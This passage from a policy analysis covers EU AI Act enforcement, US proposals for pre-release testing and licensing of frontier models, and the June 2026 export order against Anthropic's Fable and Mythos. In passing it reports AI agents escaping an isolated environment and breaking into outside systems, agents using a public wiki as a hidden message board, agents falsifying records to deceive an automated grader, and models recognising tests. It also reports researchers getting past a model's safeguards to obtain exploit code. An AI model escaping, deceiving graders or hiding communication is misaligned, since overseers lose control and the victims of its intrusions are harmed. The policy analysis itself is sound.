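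The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He also said that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

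But the AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission then announced 38 more staff for the office as a whole. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

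The office also depends on outsiders for information. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. Members of the public cannot use the office's complaints form for breaches of the model rules.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent questions about transparency and copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Office sent separate questions about safety and security to developers of some of the most advanced models.

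The year's escaped agents then became the first serious test of the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their agents' intrusions before announcing them, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But on 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The company filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers the date important because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

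OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, October 2026). The Office sent more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A duty to report incidents is of limited use when companies have not noticed them.

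The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January. It has not yet fined either company under the Act.

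### Which foreign companies the Act covers

Article 2 of the Act contains several grounds for applying it, and any one of them is enough:

- Supply in the EU: the Act covers providers that place a general-purpose model or an AI system on the EU market, even if they are "in a third country", in the wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A free product can count if the company supplies it commercially.
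- Use in the EU: the Act covers deployers of AI systems that are established or located there, such as a hospital in Lyon that uses Canadian software.
- Output used in the EU: the Act covers foreign providers and deployers of an AI system if somebody uses its output in the EU, even when the system itself runs elsewhere.

The grounds based on use and output apply to systems, not to general-purpose models. A developer therefore becomes subject to the duties for these models mainly by supplying its model in the EU, directly or inside a product.

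Before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This gives officials someone in the EU to contact, but the representative may have little money and no control over the model. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk do not need a representative.

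### An American model sold in France

The law is fairly clear when a Californian company sells an accounting firm in Lyon access to a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The company has placed the model on the EU market, so it has all the duties for models with systemic risk and must appoint a representative. The accounting firm is a deployer of whatever system it uses.

The Californian company could instead prohibit any use or distribution in the EU. If a French start-up builds the model into an app and sells the app there anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat the start-up as the model's provider. The start-up would then need to document how the model was trained, even though it played no part in training it.

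### An American agent whose output a French firm uses

If a consultancy in Texas uses an AI agent to rank applicants for a job at a French insurer and emails the insurer a shortlist, the Act covers both the consultancy, as the deployer, and the agent's provider. It applies because the insurer uses the agent's output in France, even if nobody there operates the agent. Recruitment is a high-risk use, and the detailed duties for such uses will begin on 2 December 2027. The Act would require very little if the agent only proofread a brochure.

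The disagreement is about whether the Act covers output that reaches Europe by accident. Article 2 requires only that somebody uses the output there. A recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the Act but does not bind them, refers to output that companies intend for use in the EU. If the French insurer found a Texan market report online and relied on it, Article 2 read literally could cover the report's author. It is more sensible to interpret the article as requiring intent, because otherwise a company could never know whether European law applied to its work.

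If the developer of the model inside the agent sells nothing in Europe, the output rule covers the agent as a system but does not clearly create any duties relating to the model.

### A model used only in an American laboratory

If a Californian laboratory trains a powerful model, uses it to write software and never releases it, the AI Act probably does not apply. The laboratory has not placed the model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A recital also excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The laboratory would have a weaker case for exemption if the software became an essential part of a product sold in Europe.

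The harder case is a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which sells some models in Europe while testing others in private. Constantin reports that lawyers consider such testing outside the Act because it exempts research before release. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this view because it requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use.

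The companies have the better argument when they have not released a model and have no plans to. The Commission's case is much stronger when a model is already on sale in Europe, since the exemption covers research before release. The answer is less clear for a model being prepared for release. A company must notify the Commission about such a model during training, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply at all before release.

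The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic's models got out of a supposedly isolated environment because a testing partner had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic can argue that an accident is not a real-world test. The Commission could reply that the models were operating on real computers, although the Act's definition of such testing was written for planned trials of a system's intended purpose. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* finds that the line between research and real-world use is similarly unclear in medicine, and calls for clearer guidance.

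The AI Act does not apply simply because a model causes damage in Europe. If AI agents from a laboratory with no European customers broke into a server in Graz, the victim could try to sue under ordinary law, but the AI Office might have no authority over the laboratory.

### AI agents and their supervisors

The Act regulates models and systems separately, and an AI agent involves both. If a Spanish travel company builds a booking agent on OpenAI's model, OpenAI has the duties for the model and the travel company has those for the agent, which consists of the model and its instructions, tools and access to customers' accounts. The travel company must generally ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, under a rule that began to apply on 2 August 2026.

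This division works well for faults that clearly belong to one company, but an agent can be dangerous because it combines one company's model with another's tools. A model that is harmless in a chat window may empty a bank account once the travel company gives it a payment card. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring developers to test models with the kinds of tools that users are likely to add, but a test of one agent could still miss what 700 agents do when they find a way to cooperate.

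The Commission has not issued guidelines specifically on agents. Its draft guidelines on high-risk systems address a few points about them, and on 16 November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible topic for future work, according to Uuk.

The 2026 amendments changed who supervises many agents. National authorities normally enforce the rules on AI systems, but the original Act already gave the AI Office powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* shows. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, makes the office the only supervisor of most such systems and extends its supervision to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

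The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's own agent, while a Spanish authority supervises the travel company's agent. National authorities still supervise systems in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts and products such as medical devices, even when one company makes both the model and the system. The same applies to systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

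A single supervisor makes sense for a product that one company runs in the same way in 27 countries. It also makes companies less likely to benefit from settling in the country with the weakest authority. But it makes a small office in Brussels responsible for many more products. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to act, but may wait four months to hear whether it will. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the office for that information, and the office must supply what is relevant within 30 days. This could help a Spanish authority investigate an agent that a local company built on OpenAI's model to rank job applicants. The rule does not cover the booking agent, because arranging travel is not a high-risk use.

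### Do European rules spread or keep products out?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". A company that must meet a strict standard in a large market may find it cheaper to meet the same standard everywhere. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main individual rights in European data protection law to customers around the world.

The reasoning fits some AI rules better than others. A developer that tests a model for its ability to help make biological weapons has little reason to run a less careful test for American customers, since it sells them the same model. But it can easily add a label or remove a feature for European users only.

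There is some evidence of a common standard. CSIS found that American state bills and the EU Code share four main elements: a written safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. However, CSIS describes governments and companies as influencing one another, and 20 AI companies had already made similar commitments in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code. So the EU may have reinforced a standard that was emerging anyway.

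Companies have also kept products out of Europe. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would delay its new AI features there, blaming an EU competition law. It introduced the main ones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. These decisions disadvantaged European users, but they are weak evidence against the AI Act's rules for models, which did not yet apply. In June 2026 an American export order, not European regulation, cut Europeans off from two of Anthropic's models.

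The US government's objections are a more immediate obstacle. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. The Commission can answer that the rules apply equally to Mistral, but most of the companies with the heaviest duties will be American.

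Virkkunen has acknowledged Washington's opposition but promised to keep enforcing the Act while seeking an international agreement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the EU renewed its efforts to reach an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

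## Government testing and approval before release

The European Union lets a company release a general-purpose model without asking permission, although officials can restrict or withdraw the model later. Under a licensing system, the company would have to wait for official approval. No American statute requires a licence for frontier models, though the government came close to imposing one in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic. Several proposals in Washington would require companies to submit their models for testing before release, and some would let the government refuse a release.

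### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. It proposed that an independent body license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, on conditions such as testing before release. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require testing first and leave Congress to consider licensing afterwards.

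The Act would cover systems whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, so the threshold could easily become outdated. The Department of Energy, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of the Act becoming law.

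Developers would have to take part and hand over the materials that officials request, which could include the model's code, training data, weights and details of how it was trained. Testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. They would also look for "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate a system, for example by hiding what it can do. The developer would then receive a report on the risks.

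Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) still considers the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into an active one. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding.

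Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including standards, certification and licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Collecting evidence before choosing permanent rules is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma. But LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

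The case for going further and requiring a licence depends on five claims: some harms are irreparable, tests can identify dangerous models, a regulator can run those tests well, the rule would be effective against foreign developers and developers who let anyone download their models' weights, and delay does less harm than it prevents.

### Harms that nobody can repair

Governments often regulate after a disaster. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which the United States created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Learning from accidents works if society can survive the first one, but Mark and Scher argue that it may not survive a first accident with AI that is more capable than people. And if a terrorist made a virus with a model's help and released it, nobody could call it back.

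David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence for the more extreme fears about AI, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He has since argued that companies already face enormous product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

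Some of the evidence is newer than his first remark. AI agents have since broken into other companies' systems, but the victims could repair the damage. The argument for acting before harm occurs therefore still relies partly on forecasts. Liability is no substitute in the worst cases, though, because no company could afford to pay for the damage.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Testing is better at revealing danger than at proving safety. If testers get a model to write working instructions for a nerve agent, they know it has that ability, but if they fail, they may not have tried hard enough.

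A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, describes OpenAI agents that went further and falsified their records to try to deceive an automated grader.

The Risk Evaluation Act partly addresses this by calling for blind evaluations and giving officials access to the weights. With the weights, testers can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and see what dangerous information it can provide. They can also search its internal computations for signs that it recognises the test, though that method is still unreliable. Tests can therefore show more reliably whether a model could help someone build a weapon than whether it will turn against its developer. A regulator could reasonably reject some models based on the results, but should not tell the public that the rest are safe.

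### Can a regulator do the job?

The federal government has some advantages as a tester. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, lists the government's classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers. The government would still have to compete with AI companies to hire specialists. A government collection of every company's model weights would also attract spies, and the Risk Evaluation Act has no rules on how to store the weights.

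As with sandboxes, regulatory capture is a risk, since the regulator would depend on AI companies for staff and information. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill from U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, shows how hard this is to avoid. It would create an expert board on AI risk that must include people affiliated with AI developers, because they know the technology. Members would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of votes that benefited their employers. These rules would prevent the most obvious abuses, but a member could still favour the methods their own company uses.

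Requiring approval also creates a danger of political control, because officials who can delay a chatbot's release can pressure its maker to change what it says about the president. The best protection is to let officials refuse approval only for specific dangers and to give companies quick access to a court.

The Risk Evaluation Act would be a poor starting point for such a list. Its "adverse AI incidents" include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which are matters of political judgement. Its definition of losing control covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that answered in French when its operator had specified English would meet the definition. If Congress made these definitions conditions for a licence, officials could find a reason to refuse almost any model.

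### Foreign and open-weight developers

The Act treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, so an American company could not avoid the rules by giving its model away. But a Chinese company with no American assets could ignore the fines and put its weights on a server abroad. Sacks predicts that China will win if American models have to wait for approval.

The United States could still control much of the commercial use of a foreign model by regulating the American companies that offer it. But under the bill, only a "developer" can deploy a system, and a developer is anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies one. An American cloud company that hosted a Chinese model unchanged might therefore escape the rule. A start-up that substantially modified the same model would count as a developer and face the same minimum fine as OpenAI.

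Congress could correct these definitions, but no wording would stop people from privately downloading a foreign model, which is the weakest part of the case for a licence. If foreign developers are a year behind, a licence could delay public access to a dangerous capability by up to a year. That might be enough time to repair vulnerable software but not to remove the danger.

### The price of waiting

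In August 2026 Sacks called a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He pointed out that drug and aircraft approvals can take years. Delay can also harm people, for example if a hospital suffers a cyberattack while a better defensive tool is awaiting approval.

Supporters of a licence need to show that reviewing a model before release prevents more expected harm than the delay causes. Suppose a one-month review of a model costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The review is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the decision depends on judgement. A month's review of a few frontier models is much easier to justify than a year's review of hundreds of ordinary ones.

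### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Advocates of licensing often point to industries that already require it, such as pharmaceuticals. New drugs go through laboratory research, human trials, official review and monitoring after sale, and AI could go through similar stages. But regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Unlike a drug, a model can also behave differently when it is being observed.

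The FAA approves the design of an aircraft and separately approves the manufacture of copies. Approving a design once would suit AI, since every copy of a model is identical. But frequent updates would cause the same difficulty as with self-driving cars, and customers also connect models to new tools. Nobody can fully explain why a model behaves as it does in the way that aircraft engineers can explain why a wing will hold.

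Nuclear licensing is the most useful comparison for AI models that are never released, because a reactor can endanger people nearby before it sells any electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls both the construction and operation of reactors, and requires features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher suggest that the equivalents for AI would include isolating a model from outside networks and preventing its weights from leaving the company. Models would be harder for inspectors to track than reactors, because their weights can be copied.

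### When should the duty begin?

A law could require approval before a company trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. A requirement at release is the easiest to enforce because release is public, and the Risk Evaluation Act takes this approach. The bill defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment would not have applied to the research model in OpenAI's July test.

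The Act's duty to cooperate begins earlier, when a developer takes steps to start training a system intended for commerce. If the research model had met that definition, officials could have asked to examine it, but OpenAI could have kept running it while they examined it.

If a licence were required only for release, a company that expected a long review might keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. It would gain much of the commercial benefit while the public and the regulator learned little about the model.

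Requiring approval before training would close this gap, but officials would have no model to test and could examine only the company's plans, security and earlier models. Internal deployment is a better point for a full test because the model exists but few people depend on it. However, internal deployment is hard to define, since engineers try out unfinished versions throughout training, and hard to police without inspectors inside the company. A reasonable law would require security checks before training, tests for loss of control before wide internal use, and tests of the safeguards against misuse before release.

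### Free speech and other constitutional limits

The First Amendment to the US constitution protects freedom of speech, which can include software. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program, and a federal court agreed that the program was speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but not its weights, which are instructions to a machine. Courts would probably also protect text that people produce with a model, as the users' own speech. The Supreme Court has not decided any of these questions.

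If the First Amendment applies, a licensing requirement is a "prior restraint", a limit on speech before it happens. Mark and Scher explain that courts can accept a licensing scheme if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government must justify any refusal. The Risk Evaluation Act sets no deadline for testing and no standard for approval, so Congress would have to add both if it turned the programme into a licensing scheme.

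The government would also have to justify the restriction. If a rule does not depend on what a model says, the government must show that the rule is substantially related to an important public interest. This standard might apply to a test of whether a model tries to escape its computer. Refusing to approve a model because it explains how to make a virus depends more on content, so that rule might have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to show.

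Mark and Scher believe the government could pass it for biological weapons. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof of an imminent attack. They warned in September 2025 that some courts might find loss of control too abstract. The Hugging Face intrusion has since given government lawyers a concrete example.

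Restricting AI research papers would be much harder to defend in court than licensing models. The government would have to prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to prove this when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Mark and Scher see slow administrative procedure as the greatest legal obstacle to licensing models. Courts expect Congress to grant such an important power explicitly, and an agency with that power must then follow lengthy procedures to make rules. Companies might release several new generations of models before the rules are final.

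### Access for the NSA, or an evaluator without a veto

Warner's bill, usually called the Secure AI Act, would require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Warner announced the bill on 21 July 2026.

The bill covers models that perform very well, or that somebody could modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. This definition would not become outdated as training methods improved, but a company might need to run extensive tests to find out whether the bill's testing requirement applied to its model.

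After testing the model, the NSA would offer security advice that the company could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the result as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licence. The law firm also notes that the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA is still testing after 21 days.

Before fining a company, the government would have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which a large developer could afford. The NSA has the right expertise, but it also spies on foreign computer systems, so foreign customers may object to it holding the weights of the models they use.

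OpenAI's blueprint, published in June 2026, would assign testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need an evaluation before public release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants certified outside assessors to periodically review powerful models that companies use internally.

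The deadline would prevent the queues that Sacks fears, but it would make the requirement depend on CAISI's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the rule would not have real force until the agency had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. A better design would let CAISI extend the deadline once if it found evidence of a serious danger.

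The blueprint is also more modest than OpenAI's position in 2023, when the company advocated licences. Its leaders have since moved back towards stricter rules. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on AI capability, under which companies would prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

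### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published a more demanding plan on the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.

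Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

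Requiring companies to wait before using a new AI model may delay superintelligence only modestly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses an existing model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because companies could continue their research with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on uncertain assumptions, but the reasoning is sound. The wait would be more useful if regulators spent it testing the new AI model and could then refuse to let the company use it.

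The AI commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that its tests and audits would effectively constrain companies. He worries that companies could technically comply with a risk-assessment law without being candid. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

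Sacks objects that the plan amounts to "regulatory capture", by which he means rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. A $5 million safety test would be a small expense for Anthropic but could bankrupt a company with 20 employees. Amodei limits his plan to frontier companies, so this criticism applies better to the Risk Evaluation Act, which imposes duties on start-ups that modify large models. Under Amodei's plan, a challenger would face the cost just as it became able to compete with Anthropic.

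The American Conservative adds that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic. It reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm with a contract that large has a strong reason to please its client. Congress could reduce this conflict by charging all frontier companies a fee and letting a public agency choose and pay the evaluators.

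Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes weakening companies' liability. Even if the plan would benefit Anthropic, the tests may still be necessary.

Sacks has also told Anthropic and OpenAI that they can slow down without a law, since they are the leading developers. Anthropic has slowed down somewhat, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors, and it cannot make them slow down too. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

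Such a law would be hard to enact even though Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules and could veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects more support for narrower measures, such as better protection of model weights against theft.

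## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models. The Commerce Department imposed this requirement by letter, using export law, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI. The department then lifted the requirement, but companies now know it can impose another.

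### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June. It requires the NSA director to decide which AI systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A voluntary framework lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose.

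The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not stop officials from using powers they already have under other laws, which another clause expressly preserves. A third clause prevents companies from suing to enforce the order.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of Fable's release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

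On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

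In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

Americans could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check millions of users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

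### The disputed bypass

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was.

David Sacks made the government's case, saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). An administration official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In his letter, Lutnick also cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models (Dawn, *US saw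 risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later tested eight other models, including older and weaker ones of its own, and reported that all eight could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

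Anthropic has the stronger case about this bypass on the public evidence, but Amazon's report is not public, and officials may have had classified evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). Even a minor bypass can be a warning, since Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a method that defeats most of a model's safeguards at once.

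The government may also have acted out of concern about China. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A related claim, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised it, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). If China was the main concern, a better filter on Fable would not have addressed it.

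### Fable returns and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos without a licence. His letter did not mention Fable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos initially returned only to the approved American organisations.

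By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

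OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company limited the release this way at the government's request and did not want the process to become the long-term default. The administration was to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

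Government experts ran more tests, and on 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a full launch by OpenAI, which followed two days later. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). According to the official, OpenAI alone decided when to release the model and to whom. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own statement, though the company could have voluntarily agreed to a request it disliked.

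### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the hacking test and the threshold, but not the framework itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August.

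Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources who knew about the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it excludes open models, which anyone can download. This exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

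The government has continued to withhold the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies over the secrecy (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*), and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### Controlling exports inside the country

Export controls restrict the sale of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. In the United States, a company can break them without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in Ohio shows a Canadian colleague controlled designs for a laser, the law treats this as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rule does not apply if the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States.

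The Commerce Department usually creates controls through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the method was familiar but that a ban covering every foreign national worldwide was unprecedented.

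Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when the risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, is unacceptable. That risk is a poor reason to keep Fable from civilians in countries such as Canada, though it is a good reason to keep Mythos from a Russian intelligence agency.

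### The weights, the answers or the capability

A licence requirement of this kind applies only if something is exported. When somebody in Paris asks Fable a question, a computer in the United States can process it and send back text. The export could be the model's weights, the answer or the capability the user gains.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But the weights stay on the server, so the person in Paris never receives them. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them, and could stop some of the people best able to repair a faulty safeguard from working on the model.

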